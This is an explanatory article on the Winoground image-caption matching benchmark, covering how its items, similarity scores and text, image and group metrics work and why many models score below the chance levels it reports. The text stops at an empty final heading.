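# Winoground's text, image and group scores, and what a below-chance result means

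## The task: two images, two captions and the same words

Winoground is a test for computer models that work with pictures and text together. Each puzzle has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and the model has to match each image with its caption. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues introduced the test in *Winoground* (2022) with 400 puzzles and tried a dozen existing models on it, including OpenAI's CLIP. The test gives three scores, and on two of them every model fell below the paper's figure for random guessing. This is strange because a model with no relevant ability should score at that level, not below it. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, some of which concern the scoring more than the models.

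### One item

One item has a photograph of a mug in some grass (I0) and a photograph of some grass in a mug (I1). The caption for I0 is "there is a mug in some grass" (C0), and the caption for I1 is "there is some grass in a mug" (C1).

Most people would match these captions to their photographs at a glance. The usual clues, such as the presence of a mug or grass, don't help a model, because both photographs show them and both captions mention them. The only useful difference is which thing is inside the other. The model has to work that out from the word order in the captions and the position of the objects in the photographs, then connect the two.

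The second image matters as much as the second caption. Many related tests show one image and ask the model to choose between two captions. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) calls this format 1×2 and Winoground's format 2×2. It cites earlier work in which simple rules that ignore the image rival CLIP on most 1×2 tests, for instance because the wrong captions read less naturally than the right ones. In Winoground, each caption is right for one of the images, so a model that always picks the better-sounding caption gets one image right and the other wrong.

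### How the 400 items came about

Four annotators with experience in vision-and-language research and computational linguistics made the items by hand. They had access to the Getty Images catalogue, wrote captions while looking for photographs, and were encouraged to be as creative as possible. For each item, the annotator had to prefer the pairings I0 with C0 and I1 with C1 over the two swapped pairings. The two captions also had to contain the same words "and/or morphemes" (the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "un-") in a different order.

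Both conditions are a little looser than the usual one-line description of the test. The first requires only that C0 suit I0 better than it suits I1, so C0 may be true of both images. The second allows pairs of captions whose whole words differ. In one such pair, one caption describes an uncaged bird with an opened cage door and the other describes a caged bird with an unopened cage door, so only the "un-" has moved.

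Each item gives two correct and two incorrect pairings of an image with a caption, for a total of 800 correct and 800 incorrect pairings. The dataset is small for machine learning because Thrush and colleagues prioritized clean, expert-made data over size. A single item accounts for a quarter of a percentage point on any of the scores. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Winoground*, users must register and agree to research-only use. The download also includes the scores that the models tested in the paper gave to the pairings, so other researchers can recompute the published results.

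The annotators labelled every item by the kind of swap that separates its captions, using 70 fine-grained labels in three groups. Object swaps exchange phrases that refer to things. Relation swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs. The "both" group contains items with two separate swaps, or with one swap that changes a word's part of speech. Some items also have one or more visual tags, which concern the images.

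| Tag | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 141 | "there is a mug in some grass", against grass in a mug |
| Relation | 233 | "a person sits and a dog stands", against the reverse |
| Both | 26 | "it's a truck fire", against a fire truck |
| Symbolic (visual) | 41 | three people and two windows, against two people and three windows |
| Series (visual) | 31 | the person with the ponytail packs and the other buys, against the reverse |
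| Pragmatics (visual) | 24 | "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", against the kid looking at them with the magnifying glass |

The symbolic tag marks items that require understanding a depiction such as a child's drawing. The series tag marks items whose two photographs come from the same shoot, usually with the same people, background and light. The pragmatics tag covers captions that need a non-literal reading ("it starts with Z and ends with A", for a picture of a zebra) and captions whose grammar allows two readings, one of them more natural. At most 96 items have a visual tag, so at least three quarters of the set has none.

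The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The totals for captions with one main predicate and with two, 293 and 108, add up to 401, but Winoground has only 400 items. More importantly, the reported percentages for the visual tags are only possible with 28 symbolic, 23 series and 17 pragmatics items, so the results for those tags seem to be based on even fewer items than the table of counts lists.

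### What came from the Winograd Schema Challenge

Winoground takes its name and basic idea from a test of language understanding. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed that test as an alternative to the Turing test that needed no expert judge. A typical question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The contestant has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Terry Winograd had published the model for such pairs in 1972, with town councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

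The twin sentence is there to defeat shortcuts. A program might guess the answer from the words that tend to occur near one another in large bodies of text. But the two versions differ in a single word, the surrounding statistics hardly change, and the answer flips. Winoground keeps the twins, adds a picture to each and tightens the control: no word is replaced, only moved. An order-blind model, meaning one that treats a caption as an unordered set of words, cannot tell the mug captions apart at all. (The few items with swapped morphemes are an exception, since "caged" and "uncaged" are different words.)

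Levesque and colleagues planned to give each contestant only one sentence from every pair. Elazar and colleagues later found that scoring the two sentences in a pair separately makes models look better than they are. Thrush and colleagues followed them by adding a score to Winoground that credits an item only if every comparison within it is correct.

Winoground relaxes one of Levesque and colleagues' safeguards. They wanted answers that an untrained adult would find obvious, and they rejected sentences with two sensible readings. Winoground relies on an expert annotator's preference, which is an easier condition to satisfy. In the magnifying-glass item, for example, a child who looks at people through a magnifying glass is also a child with a magnifying glass, so the first caption is true of both photographs.

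### How a model scores one image with one caption

A model takes part in the test by producing a similarity score, a number that is higher the better an image and a caption fit. Anudeep and Poddar write s_ij for the score of image i with caption j, with the image always first. One item yields four scores:

| | C0 (mug in grass) | C1 (grass in mug) |
|---|---|---|
| **I0** (mug in grass) | s00 | s01 |
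| **I1** (grass in mug) | s10 | s11 |

The correct pairings are s00 and s11. How the number comes about depends on the design of the model, and two designs matter most.

CLIP is a dual encoder. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which do not exchange any information while they work. As Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe it, the image network condenses a picture into a list of numbers and the text network does the same for a caption. A further step maps both lists into a common space, where they have equal length (512 numbers in the version called ViT-B/32). The program then scales each list, or vector, to length 1 and multiplies the two together entry by entry and adds up the products:

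s_ij = I_i · C_j

For vectors of length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP's text network is a transformer, which processes the caption as a sequence, so it can give the two mug captions different vectors. But everything CLIP will use about the arrangement of the mug and the grass has to fit into a single vector for each image and caption before CLIP compares them. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Hard Negatives Required* that this is a serious weakness, because compressing a whole image or sentence into one vector mixes nouns and adjectives from different places and loses the record of which adjective belonged to which noun.

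The other design reads image and text together. UNITER, developed at Microsoft by Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), first runs an object detector to pick out regions of the image. It then feeds the regions and their locations, and the caption's words and their positions, into one transformer, where every word can interact with every region. The model produces one vector for the image and caption together and turns it into a score between 0 and 1. In principle such a model can check the word "in" against the regions that show the mug and the grass, which CLIP cannot do.

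*LoopITR* (2022), a proposal to combine the two designs, describes joint models as typically more powerful and dual encoders as much faster, because a dual encoder can compute its vectors in advance. The difference in speed grows quickly with the number of pairings. In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues scored all 800 Winoground images with all 800 captions, which makes 640,000 pairings. A dual encoder needs 1,600 encodings for this, plus some quick multiplication, while a model like UNITER has to process every pairing separately.

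Thrush and colleagues divide the models they tested slightly differently, into "single-stream" and "dual-stream". "Dual-stream" is broader than "dual encoder" because it includes models such as LXMERT, which start with separate networks for image and text but connect them in later layers.

### What CLIP's training asks for

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images and their N texts and must identify which of the N × N possible pairings are real. In effect, it answers a multiple-choice question for each image, with all N texts as options, and for each text, with all N images as options. Training adjusts both networks to raise the cosine for the N real pairings and lower it for the N² − N wrong ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion wrong pairings. SigLIP, a later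 dual encoder, uses a different formula that classifies each pairing separately as a match or mismatch, but it also learns from whole captions and whole images in batches of mostly unrelated alternatives.

Radford and colleagues chose this method for its efficiency. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Predicting the set of words without their order was three times as efficient. They then kept the same order-free encoding of the text but switched to the matching task, which improved efficiency by another factor of four. The finished CLIP has a text network that can encode word order, but the matching task had already worked well without it.

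If the photograph of the mug in the grass turns up in a training batch, the other 32,767 captions will be about things like football matches, kitchens and wedding dresses. Hardly any will mention both a mug and grass, so the model can identify the right caption from the words alone. Word order would matter only if the batch also included a caption about grass in a mug, which rarely happens with unselected web data.

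In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well models match captions to images when the word order is scrambled. They shuffled the words of captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs, in several ways and had CLIP and other models find the matching images. Most models lost only a little accuracy. The same happened when the researchers left the captions intact but cut the images into pieces and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that ignoring order is a workable shortcut for this kind of training, and that the training does little to discourage it.

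Yuksekgonul and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, inferred from test collections of 5,000 and 1,000 images and extended to a training set of 400 million. An experiment in the same paper supports it. They trained CLIP further with wrong captions made by swapping words in the right ones, and its accuracy at telling "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", and similar pairs, rose from 63% to 81%, where guessing gives 50%. Near-identical alternatives therefore do make a difference, but it is less certain how general the improvement is, because the extra captions closely resembled the test. Pham and colleagues report that such gains often fail to carry over to wrong captions with a slightly different structure.

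UNITER's training leaves a similar gap. Its wrong pairings come from replacing the image or the caption with a randomly chosen one, and a random replacement seldom shares the words of the original. UNITER's design allows close comparison of words and image regions, but this helps little if the training examples rarely require it.

### Each pairing on its own

In Winoground the model receives one image and one caption at a time. When CLIP or UNITER computes s00 for the mug in the grass, neither the other photograph nor the other caption enters into the calculation. The evaluator collects the four numbers and compares them afterwards. Diwan and colleagues point out that a person who chooses a picture for a caption can look from one picture to the other, and the models have no equivalent of this. (The crowd workers who supplied the human baseline also judged single pairings.)

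The annotators composed the two halves of an item together and judged which caption suited which image better. The answer key is therefore a comparative judgement, whereas the model scores each of the four image-caption pairs separately. A model could correctly give the magnifying-glass caption a high score with both photographs and still not show the preference that the item requires. Even with the mug and the grass, one photograph might be clearer than the other and get higher scores with both captions. Every comparison between the two photographs would then reflect that difference as well as anything the model had detected about which object is inside the other.

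## The three scores and the answers they refuse to credit

Winoground uses an item's four similarity scores to decide whether the item passes or fails each of three tests: text, image and group. The published text, image and group scores are the percentages of the 400 items that pass each test.

| Score | An item passes if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Text | s00 > s01 and s11 > s10 | each image gives its own caption the higher similarity |
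| Image | s00 > s10 and s11 > s01 | each caption gives its own image the higher similarity |
| Group | all four inequalities hold | the item passes both the text and the image test |

Suppose a model produces these numbers for the mug item:

| | C0 (mug in grass) | C1 (grass in mug) |
|---|---|---|
| **I0** (mug in grass) | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| **I1** (grass in mug) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The text test compares the numbers along each row. The first photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other. The second scores 0.26 with its own caption and 0.25 with the other. The correct caption scores higher in both rows, so the item passes.

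The image test compares the numbers down each column. The first column passes, since 0.30 is higher than 0.25. In the second column, the caption about grass in a mug gets 0.29 with the wrong photograph and 0.26 with the right one. The item therefore fails the image test and the group test, although three of its four comparisons are right and the two correct pairings add up to more than the two wrong ones (0.56 against 0.54).

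This pattern is common in practice. Anudeep and Poddar show a real item that has it, and they report that for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, 124 items pass the text test, 45 pass the image test and 36 pass both. So 88 items pass only the text test, while 9 pass only the image test.

The scores depend only on which pairing a model rates higher, not by how much. One Winoground item contrasts "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Of the models Thrush and colleagues tested, only the large version of ViLLA paired these captions and images correctly, by a margin of 0.00013. The item counts as much towards ViLLA's score as one it got right by a wide margin.

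### Different names for the same scores

The text score measures how well a model chooses a caption for a given image, and the image score measures how well it chooses an image for a given caption. Each score is named after the thing chosen, which makes the names easy to reverse. Diwan and colleagues reverse them in the background section of their paper, where the "Image Score" compares two captions for one image, and again when they describe one of their experiments. Their discussion of CLIP's results fits the original definitions better, so the slip may affect only these descriptions.

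*BIVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formulas for a newer test but calls the text score "image-to-text accuracy" (I2T) and the image score "text-to-image accuracy" (T2I). *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two images with two questions instead of two captions, and its "image accuracy" requires right answers to both questions about an image. Because this measure keeps the image fixed and varies the text, it is closer to Winoground's text score than to its image score.

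### Why a uniform answer earns nothing

A model that prefers the same caption for both photographs is right about only one of them. If it does this on every item, it answers 50% of the individual questions correctly but has a text score of 0.

The same goes for a model that always prefers one of the photographs, perhaps because it is sharper. The model matches one caption to the right photograph and the other to the wrong one, so it answers 50% of the individual questions correctly but has an image score of 0. This happens in the mug example above, where the first photograph has the higher score in both columns.

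A model that prefers the same caption for both photographs can still pass the image test. With s00 = 0.30, s01 = 0.25, s10 = 0.28 and s11 = 0.27, C0 scores higher than C1 for both photographs, so the item fails the text test. But each caption scores higher with its own photograph, so the item passes the image test. The text score therefore penalizes a fixed preference between captions, the image score penalizes one between images, and the group score penalizes both.

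An order-blind model gives an item's two captions the same score for each photograph because they contain the same words, so s00 equals s01 and s10 equals s11. Both text comparisons are therefore ties, which fail because the inequalities are strict. If ties counted as passes, this model would have a text score of 100%. The model also fails the image test, because it ranks the two photographs the same way for both captions and so can be right for at most one caption.

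A blind model answers from the captions alone. It gives a caption the same score with either photograph, so its image comparisons are ties and its text comparisons favour the same caption for both photographs.

| Kind of model | Its four scores | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers one caption | same caption wins in both rows | 0 | can be above 0 |
| Always prefers one image | same image wins in both columns | can be above 0 | 0 |
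| Order-blind | s00 = s01 and s10 = s11 | 0, through ties | 0 |
| Blind | s00 = s10 and s01 = s11 | 0 | 0, through ties |

Real models can come close to giving the same answer every time. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) reports a test that turned the captions of Winoground's 26 "both" items into yes-or-no questions, with two "yes" answers and two "no" answers per item. mPLUG-Owl2 was right on 92.31% of the "yes" questions and 26.92% of the "no" questions. Its overall accuracy was 59.62%, above the 50% expected from guessing. But it got only 14 of the 52 "no" questions right, so it can have answered all four questions correctly on at most 7 of the 26 items.

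A low score does not prove that a model's answers are uniform, however. Most of the models in the original paper have a group score of 0% on the items whose photographs come from the same shoot. Thrush and colleagues take this to mean that the models always choose one image over the other, or one caption over the other. This is plausible, since such photographs look very similar. But an item also fails if the model scores each image higher with the other image's caption, and the individual comparisons are needed to tell this complete reversal from a uniform answer, because the three scores do not distinguish them.

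The rule about ties affects human scores too. Thrush and colleagues had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each caption matched each image, and used the share who said yes as the human similarity score. All ten workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs in its item. The item failed because the two shares were tied, even though the workers showed the expected preference with the other caption. Ties are far more likely between shares of ten people than between model scores with many decimal places. Thrush and colleagues expect human scores would be substantially higher if people saw both images and both captions together, or if many more people took part.

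### Counting twins as a set

Winoground's group score follows earlier work on Winograd schemas. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving each group of closely related questions the score of its lowest-scoring question. If answers are marked only right or wrong, a pair of twin questions earns a point only when both answers are right.

They give three reasons for the rule. Getting every question in a group right is better evidence of understanding, a wrong answer to one question casts doubt on the right answers to the others, and guesses or shallow shortcuts are less likely to earn points.

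RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on a large set of similar questions, got 89.71% of the original Winograd sentences right when Elazar and colleagues scored them separately, but it got both sentences right in only 79.41% of the pairs. It answered 28 of the 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so each failed pair contained exactly one error. Because the two sentences in a pair have opposite answers, the model must have picked the same answer for both sentences in every failed pair. On Winogrande, a larger collection of such questions, its score fell from 71.49% to 58.45% under pair scoring.

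Elazar and colleagues also removed the two possible answers from each sentence, which left nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa-large still scored 60.72% on single sentences and 40.35% on pairs, where guessing would give 50% and 25%. Scoring by pairs had not removed the shortcuts in the data. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model still earns the point for a group if a shortcut works for every question in it. Winoground has the same weakness in its few items with swapped morphemes, which a model that ignores word order could pass.

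### Tests with one image and several captions

The ARO benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues includes two sets of word-order questions, based on COCO and Flickr30k. Each question has one image, its true caption and four systematic reorderings of that caption, so random guessing is right 20% of the time.

The reorderings are often gibberish, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water", so a language model can reject them without the image. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2024) by choosing whichever caption a language model assigned the highest probability. They also tried BLIP, a model that can write captions for images, with random noise in place of the photograph.

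| Model | Uses the image | ARO, COCO word order (%) | ARO, Flickr30k word order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | no | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| CLIP | yes | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| BART | no | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| OPT | no | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| Flan-T5 | no | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| BLIP with random noise | no | 98.6 | 99.1 |

These results are weak evidence of how CLIP compares with the language models at handling word order, because the language models were in effect doing a different task. CLIP had to compare captions with a photograph, while the language models only had to recognize normal English, so a model could reach 98% here without any ability to relate words to pictures.

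Other benchmarks shared ARO's flaw. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a model that judges plausibility or one that checks grammar, neither of which sees the images, outperformed 17 versions of CLIP on 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks. They built SugarCrepe to fix the problem. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, people removed those that fit the image, and a final filter balanced the rest so that neither plausibility nor grammar pointed to the right answer. Each of the 7,512 questions has one image and two captions. On these, the two text-only models dropped to about 50%, or chance level.

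Other blind models still did well. When Lin and colleagues gave BLIP random noise instead of SugarCrepe's photographs, it scored between 70.9% and 77.1% on the three main types of question. It scored 77.1% on the type closest to Winoground, where the wrong caption swaps two parts of the right one. CLIP scored 63.3% on that type with the photographs.

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. Ten only test choosing a caption for an image, two only test choosing an image for a caption, and five, including Winoground, test both. The detailed results cover three of the ten caption-choice benchmarks. On each of these, at least one blind method had a higher average than CLIP, by 1.4 percentage points on VALSE, 7.6 on VL-CheckList and 9.5 on SugarCrepe (82.4% against 72.9%). The best blind model on SugarCrepe was a captioning model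 with extra training on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's correct captions.

Some wrong captions in SugarCrepe can be identified by their length, because they add an object or a description to the right caption. Each extra word multiplies a text's total probability by a number below 1, so longer texts are generally less probable. The language model LLaMA-13B chose the right caption in 92.0% of the questions with an added object when Udandarao and colleagues used total probability, but in only 16.3% when they corrected for length.

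Better filtering may not solve this. The grammar model that helped to filter SugarCrepe gets 52.7% on the finished test, but Udandarao and colleagues found that two other text-only models of the same family get about 68% and a larger language model gets 79.5%. They recommend several measures, including scores like Winoground's group score. The problem persists with newer models. According to *MMGist* (2026), text-only models correctly answer 66.7% of the questions on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge.

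### What pairing gains and what it costs

Winoground needs no such filter. As Lin and colleagues point out, its text score gives no credit for always preferring the likelier caption. It also gives no credit for any other preference that ignores the image, including those nobody has identified yet.

Miranda and colleagues came close to a direct test of this. They took SugarCrepe, generated an image for each wrong caption and had people discard unsuitable images, which left 2,933 items in Winoground's format. CLIP scored 76.56% on SugarCrepe and 75.83% on the new test's version of the text score. Open CapPa, a model that writes captions, fell from 90.59% to 57.72%, and its group score was 41.97%. Miranda and colleagues attribute the fall to its bias toward likely sentences. The new test has fewer items and contains artificial images, but CLIP faced the same changes and lost less than one point.

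*NaturalBench* supports the same conclusion. On six popular question-answering tests, the text-only model GPT-3.5 did much better than guessing after training on questions and answers without the images. After the same kind of training, it did no better than guessing on *NaturalBench*, where each question is paired with two images that have different answers.

The second image also lets the benchmark test whether a model can choose between images. *CompoSET* (2026) points out that wrong captions alone cannot do this, and lists scoring in both directions as a requirement for a well-controlled test. But it also criticizes tests whose paired images show different scenes, because the images then differ in much more than the detail being tested. In earlier benchmarks, an average of 97% of the pixels differ between paired images. Most Winoground pairs also come from separate shoots, so the two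 photographs in a mug item may also differ in light, background and camera angle.

The main drawback is that one wrong comparison makes the whole item count as wrong. Diwan and colleagues call the scores "relatively harsh", partly for this reason. A model that gets three comparisons right in every item has the same group score, 0, as a model that gets none right.

Strict scoring can also make a moderate weakness look severe. On *NaturalBench*, GPT-4o answered 81.6% of single questions correctly but got all four right in only 39.6% of the groups. For OpenAI's o3 the figures were 86.1% and 55.1%, and for people 97.5% and 92.1%. If the four answers were independent, a model with 81.6% accuracy would get all four right about 44% of the time, and one with 86.1% accuracy about 55% of the time. Most of GPT-4o's drop and all of o3's would therefore be expected from scoring four answers together,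 even if the models had no special difficulty with pairs.

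## What chance means for each score

Thrush and colleagues report that random guessing scores 25% on both the text and image scores and 16.67% on the group score. These figures apply to a model that assigns an independent random number to each of an item's four image-caption pairings. Other ways of guessing produce group scores from 0% to 50%, so "below chance" means little unless one specifies the guessing method.

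### Four random numbers

Suppose a model ignores the images and captions and draws s00, s01, s10 and s11 at random from the same continuous range, so that ties almost never happen. In the text test, s00 exceeds s01 half the time and s11 exceeds s10 half the time. The two comparisons share no scores, so they are independent, and the model passes the test on 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of items. The image test compares s00 with s10 and s11 with s01. These comparisons also share no scores, so the chance level is again 1/4.

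The chance level for the group score is 1/6. Multiplying the chance levels for the text and image scores would give 1/16, but the two tests aren't independent because they use the same four numbers. An item passes both tests only if s00 and s11 are each higher than both s01 and s10. Four different numbers can be ranked in 24 equally likely ways. The correct pairings take the top two places in 4 of these, with two possible orders for the top pair and two for the bottom pair, so the chance level is 4/24, or 1/6. Anudeep and Poddar argue more briefly that there are six ways to choose which two of the four scores are the highest, and only one of them is right.

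Of the 24 rankings, six pass the text test, six pass the image test and four pass both. A random model that passes the text test therefore has a 2/3 chance of also passing the image test, compared with 1/4 if the tests were independent. Only the ranking matters, so these chances are the same whether the random numbers follow a flat distribution or a bell curve.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, extend the result to sets of k images and k captions, where each correct pairing must have the highest score in its row and its column. The probability for random scores is

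(k − 1)! / (2k − 1)!

With k = 2 this is 1!/3! = 1/6, as before. With three images and three captions it is already down to 1/60.

Their proof starts from the scores of the correct pairings. For k = 2 and random scores between 0 and 1, call the lower of the two correct scores x. Both wrong scores must fall below x, which happens with probability x². Since x has the probability density 2(1 − x), the average of x² is the integral of 2(1 − x)x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

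### Other ways of guessing

Some evaluations ask a model to choose instead of collecting similarity scores. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025), a test of spatial understanding built from similar pairs, does this for generative models. For each item, the model picks between two captions for each image and between two images for each caption, making four choices in all. A model that flips a coin for each choice still has text and image scores of 25%, but its group score is only 1/16, or 6.25%.

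Separate coin flips give a lower group score because they can contradict each other. For example, they could put s00 above s01, s01 above s11, s11 above s10, and s10 above s00, which is impossible for any four numbers. Comparisons between real numbers can't contradict each other this way, so all four are more likely to be right together. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* warns that its scores are not perfectly comparable with Winoground's, and describes the original version as slightly harder because the model encodes every image and caption individually. However, a model that guesses at random is more likely to pass the original group score.

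Mixing up the two levels can reverse a conclusion. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports a group score of 9.0% for CLIP, which is above the 6.3% it gives as chance but well below the appropriate level of 16.67%. The higher level applies because CLIP produces four numbers per item and the evaluation uses each one in both the text and image tests.

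A guesser who sees both images and both captions, and knows that they form two pairs, can also do much better than 16.67% by tossing one coin for the whole item. Heads means pairing I0 with C0 and I1 with C1, and tails means the reverse. All four comparisons are right half the time and wrong half the time, so the text, image and group scores are all 50%. A model that receives the complete item and must return a one-to-one pairing should therefore have to beat 50%. The joint matching score, which Zhu and colleagues propose as an alternative metric, also has a chance level of 50%. CLIP scores each image-caption combination separately, so its four scores don't have to fit a one-to-one pairing.

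The models described earlier that always prefer the same caption, or always the same image, are at the other extreme, with a group score of 0. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) gives an example from a test where the two images in each pair have opposite correct answers to the same question. When the images were removed, the request was identical for both members of a pair, so Qwen3, Qwen2, LLaVA and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same answer to both. They were right on exactly 50% of the questions and never got both members of a pair right.

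| Way of guessing | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent random numbers | 25 | 25 | 16.67 |
| Four separate coin flips | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| One coin flip for a one-to-one pairing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always the same caption, random choice of image | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Always the same image, random choice of caption | 25 | 0 | 0 |

All five guessers get half of the individual comparisons right on average, and none of them uses any information about which caption belongs to which image. Their scores differ only because their right answers are spread differently over the items. The 16.67% chance level is therefore the expected group score for one kind of guessing, and a model with no information about the correct matches can score lower. A group score of 8% does not by itself show that a model tends to match images with the wrong captions.

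### The results in 2022

Thrush and colleagues reported scores for 19 versions of the dozen models they tested. The table shows seven of these and the human baseline. VinVL and VisualBERT, like UNITER, process image and text together in one transformer. FLAVA appears twice because it can score an image and a caption in two ways. Its "contrastive" version compares separate image and text vectors, as CLIP does, and its "matching" version processes image and text together first.

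| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Four random numbers | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| FLAVA (contrastive) | 25.25 | 13.50 | 9.00 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
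| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Nine of the 19 versions had a text score above 25%. None reached chance on the image or group score. The best image score was FLAVA's 20.50%, and the best group score was VinVL's 14.50%.

The strongest models no longer score this low. Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, and Bhattacharya reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a much smaller open model. Dual encoders have improved far less. Anudeep and Poddar tested five in 2026, and the best, a large version of SigLIP, scored 37.25% for text, 16.50% for image and 12.25% for group.

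Converting the 2022 scores into numbers of items shows how many passed only one of the two tests.

| Result for an item | Four random numbers (expected) | CLIP | UNITER (large) | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 66.7 | 32 | 42 | 6 |
| Passes only the text test | 33.3 | 91 | 110 | 56 |
| Passes only the image test | 33.3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Fails both tests | 266.7 | 267 | 234 | 334 |

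CLIP fails both tests on almost exactly as many items as a random model would. The match is probably a coincidence, since UNITER fails both on fewer items and VisualBERT on more. But all three models pass only the text test on far more items than a random model would, including VisualBERT, whose text score is below chance. When a random model passes the text test, it also passes the image test two times out of three. CLIP does so on 32 of 123 items, or about one in four, and VisualBERT on 6 of 62. A general lack of ability would not explain this imbalance.

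### Could the gaps be luck?

A random model's score on a set of 400 items would vary around the chance level. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), measures the typical size of this variation, where p is the chance level and n is the number of items. For 400 items, it is 2.2 percentage points at a chance level of 25% and 1.9 points at 16.67%. About 95% of the time, a random model would score within two standard errors of chance, which is between 20.7% and 29.3% for the image score and between 12.9% and 20.4% for the group score.

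CLIP's image score of 10.50% is 6.7 standard errors below chance. It passed the image test on 42 items, where a random model would pass 100 on average and would have less than a one in a billion chance of passing so few. Its group score is 4.7 standard errors below chance. Its text score is 2.7 standard errors above chance, which is much weaker evidence that CLIP can do any part of the task.

Thrush and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals differently, by dividing the dataset into four groups of 100 items and working out each score in each group. They then used Student's t-distribution, a standard method for small samples, to turn the four results for each score into an interval.

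| Model | Image score: standard errors below chance | Image score: authors' interval (%) | Group score: standard errors below chance | Group score: authors' interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA (matching) | 2.1 | 14.34 to 26.66 | 1.3 | 8.53 to 19.97 |
| VinVL | 3.3 | 11.21 to 24.29 | 1.2 | 6.65 to 22.35 |
| UNITER (large) | 5.1 | 6.77 to 21.23 | 3.3 | 8.45 to 12.55 |
| FLAVA (contrastive) | 5.3 | 8.55 to 18.45 | 4.1 | 5.10 to 12.90 |
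| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 6.7 | 6.29 to 14.71 | 4.7 | 4.56 to 11.44 |
| LXMERT | 8.3 | 3.10 to 10.90 | 6.8 | 2.70 to 5.30 |
| VisualBERT | 10.4 | 0.00 to 6.29 | 8.1 | 0.00 to 3.55 |

The two methods mostly agree. The authors' interval for the image score lies entirely below 25% for 18 of the 19 versions, all except FLAVA's matching version. Their interval for the group score lies entirely below 16.67% for 17 of the 19, all except VinVL and the same version of FLAVA, whose shortfalls could easily be luck. The text scores are more mixed, with seven intervals entirely above 25%, four entirely below, and eight that include it. CLIP's interval is barely among the seven, starting at 25.03%.

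The paper's intervals are rather unreliable because each spread is estimated from only four numbers. For the text score, the interval extends 12.2 points either side for FLAVA's matching version but only 1.5 points for one version of an older model, VSE++. The standard error formula gives roughly 5 and 4 points for the same two results. It is the better guide, although it treats the 400 items as independent, which may not be quite true because one small team wrote them together.

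Luck is a bigger problem for the results on individual tags. Twelve of the 19 versions have a group score of 0% on the items whose photographs come from the same shoot. There are only 23 such items, so a random model would pass fewer than four on average and none about 1.5% of the time. On the 17 pragmatics items, it would pass none about 4.5% of the time. A single model's 0% on either tag is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though luck is an unlikely explanation for 12 zeros out of 19. CLIP passes the text test on 21 of the 26 "both" items, far more than a random model could plausibly pass, even with so small a sample.

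Larger datasets show the same shortfall. For *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2025) built four sets of 1,000 items from computer-rendered scenes in which the two captions swap colours, sizes, materials or quantities. The largest SigLIP 2 model they tested, a newer dual encoder, had image scores between 7.8% and 15.8% and group scores between 2.2% and 4.9%. With 1,000 items, the standard errors are only 1.4 and 1.2 points. On another set of 427 items with human-written captions, the same model was far above chance on the text score (75.4%) but far below it on the image score (9.1%).

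All these calculations test only whether the four similarity scores are independent random numbers. They rule this out for CLIP, but they don't rule out a model that cannot identify the right pairing and tends to favour one of the two images, since such a model would be expected to have a low image score.

### Repeating the measurement

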